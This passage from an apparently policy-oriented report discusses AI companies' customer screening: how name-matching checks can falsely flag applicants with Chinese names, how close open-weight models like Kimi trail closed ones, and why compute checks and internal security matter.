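The survey had no comparison group of other scientists, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond. Wanting to avoid federal grants also doesn't mean giving them up. Even so, the answers suggest serious harm to any program that depends on talented people applying. The same could happen at American AI developers, which employ many researchers born in China.

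An average error rate can hide the fact that a check wrongly flags some groups far more often than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 hypothetical applicants have Chinese names, and that they account for 400 of the 498 false alarms because the check relies on matching names. The check would wrongly flag about 40 percent of applicants with Chinese names and about 1 percent of the others, although its overall false alarm rate would still be 5 percent. Name matching makes such a disparity more likely because many people share the most common Chinese names, and different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet.

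AI companies can reduce the harm by checking for specific ties, such as a current job or contract, and ignoring birthplace. GAO describes an SBIR application from a team that included several people who had published with coauthors in foreign countries. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration sensibly made the award without conditions because those coauthors weren't part of the project. AI companies should also measure false alarms separately for different groups.

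### The limit set by downloadable models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers never has to pass a customer check.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

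Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. An undated comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

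For many uses, then, a check on model customers delays a determined user by months at most. Restricting American releases of open models would do little to lengthen that delay, because the best open model is Chinese. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Customer checks might still affect how quickly open models catch up. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, and other companies of copying Claude. If copying helped Moonshot, stopping it could widen the gap, but nobody has shown how much of Kimi's performance came from Claude.

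Checks on computing power are harder to avoid by downloading a model, because the user still needs chips to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A small group can run a downloaded model for a few tasks, but a company that wants to serve millions of people or train a larger model has to buy or rent many chips.

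Customer checks don't protect developers' unreleased models, since no customer has access to them. Raschka compares only models that the public can use and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. To protect unreleased models, a developer has to watch its own staff, partners and computer systems.
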